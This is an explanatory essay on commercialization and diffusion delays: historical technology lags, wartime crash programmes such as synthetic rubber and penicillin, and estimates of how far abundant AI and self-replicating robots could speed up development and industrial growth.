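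Manuelli and Seshadri suggest that nuclear power follows the same logic. Reactors' share of American electricity rose from less than 4 percent in 1971 to about 20 percent by 1990, an increase they attribute to the oil price rises of the 1970s. The example is weak because utilities had ordered most of those reactors before the first price shock in 1973.

The same reasoning applies better to factories. Motors spread fastest when electricity was getting cheaper and labour more expensive, and an owner who kept a working steam plant may have been making the most profitable choice. The water-powered mills in North Carolina also fit this explanation, since a water wheel costs little to run once the dam is built. Complementary investment and profit-seeking are therefore compatible explanations, and differ mainly over what would have shortened the delay. Cheaper motors would have helped an owner whose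 only objection was the price, but Devine's figures suggest that in an old factory even a free motor would have saved little.

### How long technologies take to reach other countries

If buildings, power lines and skills determine how fast a technology spreads, it should reach countries at different times even after it has been shown to work elsewhere. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag varied widely across countries and technologies.

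Researchers estimate these lags by comparing curves of a technology's use over time in different countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) describes curves with nearly the same shape in each country, shifted sideways or up and down. A sideways shift means the technology arrived later. A downward shift means people use it less intensively after it arrives, perhaps because of barriers or distorted markets, so a country with a short adoption lag can still have few machines.

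Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries differ about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per person. The same countries also tend to lead or trail across technologies. This suggests that much of the delay comes from conditions that many technologies share, such as electricity supply, schooling or government, though the rankings cannot show which.

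Newer technologies have reached countries sooner. Comin and colleagues also found that lagging countries closed the gap by an average of 4 percent a year, which halves it in about 17 years, and that they caught up three times as fast with technologies developed since 1925 as with older ones. Lagging countries can often use the roads, power grids and engineers that earlier technologies required. But the sample of recent technologies may be biased towards quick ones, because slow ones have had little time to spread and attract attention. Faster spread between countries is compatible with Bento and colleagues' finding that the formative phase has not become shorter. A country that imports a finished product skips most of the first producers' wait, even if the time to the first mass market stays the same.

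## Crash programmes: delay when money and demand are not scarce

Crash programmes remove most of the delay caused by finance and demand, and officials often suspend rules and set other work aside. The time these programmes still take is therefore a rough guide to how much time physical processes and know-how require. Most examples come from wars.

### How fast output grew

In their report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after six sudden increases in demand. A yearly multiplier of 2 means that output doubles every year. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their multipliers.

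| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 | 5 months |
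| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock raises the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". That range excludes drones, which had a lower ratio, and rubber, which had a higher one. Even the narrower range is wide once growth compounds. If a product's output had been doubling every three years, three years of faster growth would multiply it by 5.5 at the bottom of the range and by 21 at the top. The ratio for drones would give about 3.4, and the ratio for rubber about 200.

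The multipliers also average over years of very uneven growth. PSLC, an educational site about polymers, gives American output of the main wartime rubber as 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. Output grew 49-fold in 1943, 3.7-fold in 1944 and 13 percent in 1945. The averages depend on the starting figure too. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) puts American output of all synthetic rubber in 1941 at barely 8,000 tonnes, most of it unsuitable for tyres. American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program* gives 230 tons, probably because it leaves out the speciality kinds. Output of synthetic rubber reached about 770,000 tons in 1944, so average growth from 1941 was 4.6-fold a year using the ICIS figure and 15-fold using the American Affairs figure.

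Tanks, aircraft and shells had been in military use for decades, so their multipliers mainly measure how fast factories can make more of a familiar kind of product. Synthetic rubber was almost new to American industry, so it is a better test of commercialization delay.

### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquests in South-East Asia in early 1942 cut off 97 percent of America's natural rubber supply. The German company IG Farben had already developed Buna S, a synthetic rubber suitable for tyres, in 1929, and Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired the American patents. By 1940 the Soviet Union had the world's largest synthetic rubber industry, and Germany made 70,000 tonnes in 1941. Buna S is about three parts butadiene, a gas, to one part styrene. American companies already sold styrene, but they had little experience of making butadiene, which had no other commercial use.

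The table mostly follows the economic historian Alexander Field's timeline in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (2025). A long ton is 2,240 pounds, slightly more than a tonne.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Summer 1940 | Government advisers recommend plants for 100,000 long tons a year |
| February 1941 | Jesse Jones, the head of federal lending, cancels the programme |
| May 1941 | Jones agrees to a 40,000-ton programme |
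| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor; no butadiene plant is under construction |
| January to April 1942 | The target rises from 400,000 to 800,000 tons |
| February 1943 | The first plant making butadiene from alcohol opens |
| April 1943 | The first plant making it from petroleum opens |
| February 1944 | The largest petroleum plant opens |
| Spring 1944 | Rubber output catches up with wartime demand |

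Denain and Rivière say the industry took four years to build, which is right if the count starts in the summer of 1940. But for the first year and a half, neither money nor demand was guaranteed. Jones doubted that war would cut off the supply and did not want to waste public money. Not all of this time was lost, because Standard Oil kept designing a butadiene plant at its own expense, and work on three rubber plants had begun by September 1941. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) puts the delay in starting the butadiene plants at more than a year. The crash programme ran from January 1942 to the spring of 1944, about 28 months. In the spring of 1941, Frank Howard of Standard Oil had forecast 24 to 30 months, while Jones's agency had suggested 18.

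Once the programme started, many steps ran in parallel. The government exempted the companies from antitrust law so that they could pool their patents, and the companies agreed on standard factory plans. Contractors built 51 plants for about $700 million, including separate plants for butadiene and finished rubber. At Institute, West Virginia, nearly 7,000 people worked 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, and three rubber units were running seven months after construction began.

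Butadiene took longer. Standard Oil wanted to make it from petroleum with a process that nobody had tried on a large scale. The planners relied almost entirely on petroleum until May 1942, when they raised the planned output from alcohol to 220,000 tons a year. Three alcohol plants with that combined capacity opened 9 to 15 months later. The petroleum plants needed more valves, heat exchangers and stainless steel, which other war programmes also needed, and makers of aviation fuel competed for one of their raw materials. Field's figures imply that by June 1944 the alcohol plants had made about 30 percent more than their rated capacity since opening, while the four petroleum plants had made about 40 percent less. Two of the petroleum plants had been open for less than six months, but the shortfall resembles what RAND later found at pioneer plants with unproven steps.

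Field argues that starting with alcohol would have been faster and cheaper in wartime, because America had large grain surpluses. American Affairs gives the planners' side, which is that explosives makers also needed alcohol and that most of the industrial supply came from Cuban molasses, which German submarines could intercept. Even in 1945, butadiene cost 41 cents a pound from alcohol and 10.5 cents from petroleum, so the faster route would have been a poor basis for a peacetime industry.

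The date when the delay ended also depends on whether price is taken into account. Time's wartime report *Rubber Toward a Triumph* gives the price of Buna S as 36 cents a pound, while natural rubber had averaged about 10 cents in peacetime. Manufacturers also had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber for almost every product, and the mixture took up to a third more labour to process. The crash programme had achieved mass production by 1944, but not yet at a price that buyers in an ordinary market would have paid.

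Guayule, a desert shrub, was another source of rubber, but it takes four years to mature and money could not speed that up. Congress voted $45 million for it in March 1942, and that October the authorized area rose to 500,000 acres. The war ended before the plants sown that year were mature, and farmers ploughed most of them under.

### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but in early 1941 an Oxford University team was still struggling to make enough for a handful of patients. That June two of its members, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, took the mould to the United States. Andrew Moyer, at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, suggested growing it in corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch factories, and this greatly raised the yield. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that a mould from a market cantaloupe produced six times as much penicillin as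 Fleming's strain.

Producers then had to move from flasks to large tanks. According to Time's *Penicillin Production*, another wartime report, the tanks cut the mould's minimum growth cycle from six days to three and helped to lower the price by nearly 85 percent. Half of the original cycle was therefore due to the production method rather than a biological limit.

Much of the know-how for growing moulds in tanks already existed. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* describes how companies grew other moulds in large vats to make acids for food, and Pfizer had made citric acid from a mould since 1919. Bud (2011) describes an active network of specialists in deep fermentation before the war. Pfizer still hesitated to spend millions on tanks, because a rival might then find a cheaper process. Pfizer bought an old ice factory in Brooklyn in early 1943, and its works superintendent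 searched nearby states for second-hand boilers and elevators, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers*.

MIT Technology Review reports that other companies faced the same shortages and at times competed for equipment with the laboratories building the atomic bomb. A crash programme can therefore create delays of its own, so the delay that remains is not due only to physics and know-how. In Britain, where the Oxford team had worked, German air raids and shortages of workers and materials slowed production, according to the article *Alexander Fleming*.

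American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945, according to HistoryNet. It grew 78-fold in the first year and 4.3-fold in the second, much like rubber output. By June 1944, three years after Florey and Heatley arrived, there was enough to treat the Allied wounded in Normandy. Testing caused little delay because doctors could see within days whether an infection was clearing.

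### Why output can soar while productivity falls

Field's *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* finds that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to make it, fell by 5.1 percent a year in American manufacturing between 1941 and 1945. By the end of the war, factories got about 18 percent less out of the same inputs, and in 1948 productivity was still about 9 percent below its 1941 level. Field disagrees with the many economists who have treated wartime production as proof that making more of a product makes factories more efficient. Robert Gordon, for example, argues that the lessons of the war permanently raised American productivity.

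Output can rise steeply while productivity falls if factories add workers and machines even faster. Suppose labour grows by 40 percent and capital by 50 percent. If labour counts for 70 percent of inputs, as in Field's calculations, total inputs grow by 43 percent. If output grows by only 30 percent, productivity falls by 9 percent.

The labour hours and unit costs of individual products did fall during the war, as the experience curves for ships and aircraft show. But each change of product sends a factory back towards the start of a new curve. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) illustrates this with the B-24 and B-29 bombers. Suppose the cost of an old bomber falls from 100 to 60, and that of its replacement from 200 to 100. If the new bomber is worth two old ones, the factory has become more efficient, because the equivalent of one old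 bomber now costs 50 instead of 60. If it is worth only one and a half, that equivalent costs 67, and the factory has become less efficient even though the cost of each bomber fell.

The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24 on average, and no market price exists to show whether it was three times as good. Field therefore puts more weight on the comparison between 1941 and 1948, both largely peacetime years. That result depends on how one counts government-owned factories and machines. An earlier draft, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2018), left them out and found a fall of 0.55 percent a year. With them included, the fall is 1.4 percent a year. Many of the machines could make only weapons, so part of the larger fall may reflect equipment that peacetime factories hardly used.

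Field blames the wartime decline in productivity mainly on abrupt changes in what factories made, along with shortages, hoarding and stoppages. In passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), Field accepts that learning by doing helped between 1942 and 1943, but not enough to make up for the drop the year before. This is compatible with Ilzetzki's finding that aircraft plants short of capacity became more productive when orders surged. Ilzetzki measured production lines for particular aircraft, while Field's figures also include the productivity lost when whole industries switched to new products. A company converting a factory to a new technology has to pay for both the switch and the expensive early units.

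### Limits of the method

Governments choose nearly ready technologies for crash programmes. Field notes that every aircraft the United States used in large numbers during the war had been designed before Pearl Harbor, and all but four had already flown. Morris concludes in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program* that the government's research effort was better at improving existing products than at creating new ones. Buna S reached mass production in America about 15 years after its laboratory discovery, and penicillin about 16 years after. The COVID-19 vaccines also drew on more than a decade of earlier research. Some of those earlier years might have been avoidable, since hardly anyone worked on penicillin for much of the 1930s, but how many cannot be inferred from a crash programme that started later.

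Wartime buyers also accept waste and danger that ordinary customers would not. Aircraft makers resisted design changes that would slow their assembly lines, so thousands of new planes flew straight to modification centres, where workers replaced newly installed equipment. Some Liberty ships cracked because of poor welds. Field calculates that buying and storing enough natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million, whereas building and running the synthetic plants cost more than $2 billion.

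A crash programme also delays other products. American factories stopped making cars in February 1942, which freed plants and workers for tanks and aircraft. Television had gone on sale in 1939, but the government banned the production of sets from April 1942 to August 1945. Growth in public infrastructure such as roads, bridges and water systems fell from 4.17 percent a year between 1929 and 1941 to 0.15 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. The wartime multipliers for tanks and fighters therefore show how fast a few industries can grow when they take resources from the rest of the economy, and a country could not reach them in every industry at once.

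## Which parts of the delay more intelligence could shorten

A crash programme can have plenty of money and orders but still run short of people who know how to design, test and fix things. Artificial intelligence might make that skill plentiful too. The remaining delay would then depend on which steps had been waiting for someone to think rather than for something else.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

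Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes up this question in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is zero. Amodei suggests asking in the same way how much being smarter helps with a given task. The essay imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five factors would still limit them:

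- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals live at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- *The need for data.* Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, habits and governments change slowly, sometimes for good reasons.
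- *Physical laws.* Chips, for example, become unreliable if engineers pack the transistors too tightly.

The speed of the outside world and physical laws account for the time taken by physical processes and testing, and human constraints account for much of the delay from institutions and markets. None of the limits is specific to production know-how. The closest is the need for data, because factories learn by finding their faults.

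Amodei expects these limits to be tight at first and to loosen later as AI systems find ways around them. For example, the systems might develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He rejects both the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

### The argument for a low ceiling

The case that more intelligence would remove only a small part of the delay has four premises:

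1. Some steps take a fixed amount of elapsed time.
2. Those steps lie on the critical path.
3. No cheaper evidence can replace them.
4. Human institutions keep their own pace.

If all four are true, the ceiling formula applies, and the fixed steps limit the speed-up however much intelligence becomes available.

Most people agree that some steps take a fixed time, but they often include steps that a better method could shorten. The makers of penicillin and Superwood, for example, both found much faster methods. The usual objection is that a faster method has a minimum time too, since the penicillin mould still needed three days in the tanks.

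Fixed steps also make up less of the critical path than they might seem. Drug programmes often stand idle between trial phases, and the first thin fuel pins at Idaho spent longer waiting for a hot cell than in the reactor. Defenders of the low ceiling can reply that fixed steps account for most of the time once the others shrink, as they did in Pfizer's final vaccine trial. But Pfizer had already removed most of the other delays, so that trial is a poor guide to how much delay developers could remove from an ordinary programme.

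The premise about cheaper evidence is harder to settle. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Amodei that nobody can be confident a bottleneck is unavoidable when AI systems could put many times more thought into a problem than civilization has ever put into one. Other critics expect capable robots to run experiments at least ten times as fast as people do.

AI systems could also choose better experiments, as Amodei accepts in a footnote, and so need fewer rounds of testing. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate recipes for a material works, and each round of testing takes six months. Tests that split the remaining candidates in half need ten rounds, or five years. Tests that sort them into ten groups need three rounds, or 18 months. Testing all 1,000 at once needs only one round, but that still takes six months.

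Any substitute for evidence that is slow to gather needs to be checked against that kind of evidence, as the models of creep and nuclear fuel had to be. An AI system could check a new method against old records almost immediately, but an unfamiliar material has no such records. Simulation is also limited where small errors grow. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

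Greenblatt's argument makes it likely that at least some bottlenecks are temporary. It does not show how long they will last, however, and a workaround that takes eight years to develop and check will not help a product due in five.

Institutions can also move quickly, as the FDA did with the COVID-19 vaccines and Germany did with its gas terminal. Both governments were responding to an emergency, and a more intelligent applicant would not create that urgency.

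### Whether organizations set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that slow institutions will delay AI's effects. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to matter a great deal, but over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and spreading them through the economy, which may require new laws and changes in how companies are organized. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention would do little to speed up the others.

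Safety limits how quickly software is adopted in work where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Complicated models are harder to test. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

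Elsewhere the limit is habit and organization. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are more than two years old and describe the start of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on the example of the slow spread of electric motors in factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI's effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing quickly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI systems. Some readers had mistaken their view for a forecast that AI progress would stall. AI also tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while regulation or other outside constraints hold up the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn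 to improve themselves.

The main opponents of the view that AI is a normal technology, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predict in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become so capable that most claims about what it cannot do will be irrelevant. The two camps set out their differences in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The prediction is more directly about the limits of AI's abilities than about how long a licensing office takes to reach a decision.

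*Lab vs. Life*, an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts, suggests that start-ups or countries with few rules might adopt AI early and out-compete everyone else. AI may also be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, whereas electric motors needed new factory buildings. Competition would put pressure on slow regulators, but a product approved in one country would still need approval in others, and companies may take years to apply there, as they do with new drugs in Japan.

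Much of this debate is about how fast AI itself will spread. A new battery or alloy is delayed twice, first while its developer reorganizes its work around AI, and then while the product is tested and finds buyers.

### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, roughly a tenfold speed-up. If that meant each drug would reach patients ten times sooner, the ten years that typically pass between a new drug's first human trial and its approval would become one. The steps that AI sped up would have to account for at least 90 percent of the present delay, even if AI made them instant.

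Amodei's forecast requires much less if it is about the number of discoveries made each year, which is where he begins. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, and most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them at once. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

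Such examples are easier to pick with hindsight, because nobody lists the equally odd ideas that led nowhere. Those 25 years also came before there was a working prototype, so discovering CRISPR sooner would have brought its products to market earlier without shortening their commercialization delay.

The table shows how many new products would be on sale ten years after such an AI arrived, measured in years of discovery at the present rate. It includes only products discovered in those ten years.

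| Time from discovery to market | Discovery ten times as fast | Discovery twenty times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 years | 25 | 50 |
| 5 years | 50 | 100 |
| 1 year | 90 | 180 |

Halving the time to market is enough to reach the lower end of the forecast if discovery is ten times as fast, and cutting it by a quarter is enough if discovery is twenty times as fast. But if products still took ten years to reach the market, none would arrive in time, however many discoveries AI made.

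Ten times as many drugs would also need ten times as many trials, and companies already find it slow to recruit patients. Amodei answers that trials are long mostly because today's drugs barely work. The formula for how many events a trial must observe supports this. A trial of a drug that cuts a yearly risk from 4 to 1 percent needs about 900 patients followed for a year, compared with about 14,500 for a drug that cuts it to 3 percent. Better drugs could therefore shorten a wait that looks purely biological. The smaller trial would probably miss rare harms, though. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, researchers must give the drug to about 3,000 people.

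Amodei estimates that the whole path for a drug could take about one year, so his forecast depends on developing each drug much faster as well as making more discoveries. The COVID-19 vaccines took about that long, but they built on more than a decade of earlier research. He suggests that regulators could have approved them in about two months. Doses and follow-up took 82 days for a typical Pfizer volunteer, so approval that early would have meant accepting less evidence of safety.

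Latency matters most when developers learn from failure. Amodei's forecast allows for "a few tries". Three consecutive tries would take three years if each took one year, but 15 years if each took five, which is longer than the period the forecast covers.

### Physical and testing time

Abundant skilled thought would shorten the time spent on physical work mainly by reducing the number of experiments needed. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has estimated how long a particular technology would take to develop with plentiful AI workers. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers, their speed and the equipment they control, and then estimating the time. It adds that forecasts of economic growth cannot supply this estimate, because growth is a poor guide to when any one technology arrives.

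The hypothetical nuclear fuel programme from earlier illustrates the method. It has three rounds, each with four years in a reactor and two years of work on samples, for a total of 18 years. If AI workers halved the time spent on samples, the programme would take 15 years. If their models also made one round unnecessary, it would take ten. If they needed only one round and did all the other work instantly, four years of irradiation would remain, unless they also found a faster test that a regulator trusted.

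A shortage of equipment can also limit what more intelligence achieves. The research organisation Forethought expects very fast industrial growth from AI, but its paper *The Industrial Explosion* accepts that some technologies may not speed up until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments. For the Idaho pins, a second hot cell would have helped more than a second team of analysts.

### Production know-how and tacit skill

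Some factories improve slowly because too few people have time to look for faults, as Levitt and colleagues suspected at the car plant. Software that examined every logged operation could keep working on old problems while a new car model introduced new ones. It would save the most time in plants that already record far more data than their staff can read.

Rare faults still have to happen before anybody can find them. If a fault affects one car in 1,000, the first few hundred cars will probably not show it. Software also cannot find a cause that no instrument measures, although it might suggest more things to measure.

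Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can pick up tacit knowledge quickly. Organizations leave much of what they know unwritten, so AI would have to learn it through practice, sector by sector and sometimes company by company. Privacy rules and trade secrets would limit how much one company's system could learn from another's. They give self-driving cars as an example. According to Second Thoughts, the game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars took about 20 years to develop because engineers had to prove each version in careful trials on real roads.

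In an article on data shortages, Forethought considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its researchers looked for strong bottlenecks of this kind and doubted that they would stop AI progress from accelerating. Their claim is about AI progress as a whole, so there could still be long delays in occupations where practice is slow or dangerous.

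Copying AI engineers could shorten the delay more than faster learning would. Second Thoughts reports the writer Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that a company could make a million copies of the AI equivalents of its best engineers, including their tacit knowledge. Engineers would still have to find the faults in the first plant of a kind, but copies could bring everything they learned to later plants. Each Chinese steel plant that received Soviet machines without training could have kept a copied engineer permanently.

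Copies of an AI system would be least useful for work done by touch, such as connecting a cable out of sight, because most robot hands have little sense of touch. This may be a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because an AI system needs no hands to help adjust equipment and reorganize work, and much of the car plant's knowledge seemed to be in its equipment and the way its work was organized.

### Finance, permits and buyers

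Better judgment could help good projects get funding. If AI systems could predict cost overruns for new technologies as well as RAND's equation explained them at past pioneer plants, lenders could more easily tell a sound first plant from a hopeless one. They would still refuse a plant that was bound to lose money. In the example of the twenty plants, AI would remove the early losses only if it could foresee enough of the lessons from the early plants for the first to cost about what the fifth would have.

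AI could also prepare applications faster, which would help where the applicant causes the delay. Tesla caused part of the delay at Grünheide, and an AI system could have redrafted its huge application quickly after each change of plan, but residents would still have needed time to read it and object.

If AI makes applications easier to prepare, offices might receive more of them, which could even lengthen the wait. For example, an office might be able to process 100 applications a year, with random variation in both when they arrive and how much work each one needs. An application would then spend about five weeks there on average if 90 arrived each year, but a year if 99 did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar in law and scientific research, where competitors use the time they save to try to outdo one another. The office could also use AI, if its rules allow that and the public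 trusts the result.

Buyers of long-lived equipment are harder to hurry. A steelmaker that rebuilds its plant every 25 years will not scrap a working furnace just because a better design arrives a decade sooner. It would replace the plant early only if a new process saved enough money to cover the cost, and more intelligence could help by finding such a process.

### Task speed and elapsed time

Speeding up a task shortens a project only if the task is on the critical path. Suppose software cuts the writing of a regulatory filing from eight weeks to one, while statisticians work in parallel on a six-week analysis. The company files only two weeks sooner, because it must still wait for the analysis. Writing takes 88 percent less time, but a ten-year drug development project gets only 0.4 percent shorter.

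Automated laboratories are also limited by how long experiments take to run. Amodei notes that cultures and chemical reactions can take days or weeks, with no obvious way to speed them up. If each experiment needs one day of handling and nine days of growth, a robot that handled samples instantly would shorten the cycle by 10 percent. But the same robot might run a hundred experiments at once, which would raise throughput far more.

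Tufts estimates that AI agents could cut ten weeks of elapsed time from the development of a cancer drug, but this is a potential saving. Completed programmes can't yet be used to test the estimate, because the typical drug approved in 2025 entered human trials about ten years earlier, long before companies had such agents. At the same pace, an AI-designed drug that entered trials in 2021 would win approval around 2031.

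AI's effect should appear sooner in the lengths of individual stages. But in 2025, both enrolment and the gaps between trials grew longer. This does not show that AI had no effect, because other changes, such as the larger share of cancer trials, may have outweighed any time it saved.

AI may shorten programmes indirectly by improving the choice of drugs. The IQVIA Institute's early sign of better results concerns drugs' success rate, which mainly affects throughput. But a higher success rate could also shorten the gaps between trials, which companies leave partly because most drugs in Phase II never reach Phase III. If 80 percent did, the expected waste on $10 million of early preparation would fall from $6.4 million to $2 million, and more companies would have reason to prepare before the Phase II results arrived.

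## Estimates of how fast an automated economy could build

If AI could run factories and build new ones, it might also shorten the last part of the delay, when output grows from a first plant to mass production. Three recent estimates suggest how fast that growth could be. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimated in May 2025 how quickly robots could multiply. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) did the same for a whole economy in which AI and robots do all the work. Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots human managers could produce after a sudden rise in demand.

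| Estimate | Physical time | Production know-how | Institutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Rough allowance for building factories | AI as able as the best people; costs follow experience curves | Not part of the calculation | Robots double in about a year, then faster |
| Binder | Waits for buildings and equipment | New plants match today's average at once | May delay the start | Output doubles in about a year, or under two with construction lags |
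| Denain and Rivière | Factory building and supply of parts | Human engineers and workers | Present-day construction times | 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 |

### Robots that pay for their own copies

Davidson and Hadshar begin with AI systems that direct human workers, and estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Most of the increase comes from expert guidance, which might double workers' output, and better-run firms, which might triple it. The estimate for better-run firms rests on studies in which the most productive firms achieve 1.7 to 3.7 times the average productivity.

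Better management may not close most of that gap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind the article, Binder draws on research that links only about a third of the productivity gap between factories to management, research, computing and workers' education. If an average factory closed that third of its gap with one at the 90th percentile, its output would rise by about 12 percent.

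Once robots can do the physical work, growth depends on how fast robots and factories can produce more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar first divide the value that manufacturers add in a year by the value of their buildings and machines. For example, factories that add $1 of value a year for every $2 of buildings and machines need two years to produce as much value as their buildings and machines are worth. Better management would shorten that time, but Davidson and Hadshar do not apply the full sixfold gain because new factories are hard to build quickly. They estimate a doubling time of about one year.

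Their second calculation assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it earns the price of a copy in five months. The copies also need factories, which raises the estimate to a year or less. A year's earnings would pay for one robot and $140,000 of buildings and machines.

Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the second method, whose result depends heavily on the robot's price. Binder's robot costs $30,000, replaces a worker paid $30 an hour and works around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Payback time also isn't a physical limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that outside investors could buy robots faster than robots pay for themselves, and growth would then depend on how fast factories could build them.

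Both calculations assume that owners reinvest everything. Only about 20 percent of output goes into investment today. Forethought accepted, in reply to a reader, that doublings would take five times as long at that rate. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect the first real-world doublings to take a few years.

### Whether experience curves would speed up the doublings

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as production grows, because cheaper robots earn the cost of a copy sooner. They estimate from past experience curves that halving the doubling time takes one to five doublings of production. The table starts with a doubling time of one year and follows ten doublings, which would turn 100,000 robots into about 100 million.

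| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Equivalent learning rate | Time for ten doublings | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never halves | 0% | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 13% | 5.8 years | 3 months |
| 3 | 21% | 4.4 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 50% | 2 years | 9 hours |

They then extend the curve through about 30 doublings, until robots use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The doubling time at that point is a few days in their cautious case, a few hours in the middle one and less than a second in the fastest, which no factory could achieve. They warn that factories, machines or infrastructure might follow a less favourable curve than robots and slow the rest, as the slower parts of an electrolyser project do.

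Past learning curves may also overstate how much costs would fall, because production was not the only cause of past declines. Suppose a product's cost has fallen by 20 percent with each doubling of output, output has doubled every two years, and half of the fall came from progress elsewhere. If output starts doubling every month, that outside progress adds almost nothing between doublings, and each doubling lowers the cost by only about 11 percent. The wartime data on unit costs give an even smaller decline of 4 percent per doubling, and at that rate halving the cost would take 17 doublings.

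Davidson and Hadshar partly answer this. One of the studies they use measures experience as cumulative research spending, and they assume research on robots would double along with the number of robots, since more robots allow more experiments. AI could speed up research in other industries too. A reader suggested that very capable AI would learn more from each robot, which would make the curve steeper. Forethought replied that learning ten times as much would lower costs once, after which they would fall at the old rate, but it accepted that better ways of organising research might have a more lasting effect.

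### An economy that copies itself

Binder avoids the problem by assuming that production methods stay as they were in 2017. The US government's tables for that year record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out what each industry uses up to make a dollar's worth of goods, such as the ore and electricity that go into steel.
2. Add the buildings and machines it needs, and how fast they wear out.
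3. Replace its workers with robots and computing. One robot body does the work of about four full-time employees, because it works day and night.
4. Find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together if all their output goes back into production.

The last step is simple if the economy makes only one product, a machine that makes machines. If $100 of machines steadily produce new ones at a rate of $59 a year, after replacing those that wear out, and the new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles in about 14 months. For an economy with hundreds of industries, Binder uses a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised.

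The next table converts the growth rates in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* into doubling times. Each row adds a cost to those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as now (months) | Plants run around the clock (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 |
| Waits of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 18 | 14 |
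| Some output goes to consumers | 36 | 26 |

The last row slows growth most, and it depends on how much people choose to consume.

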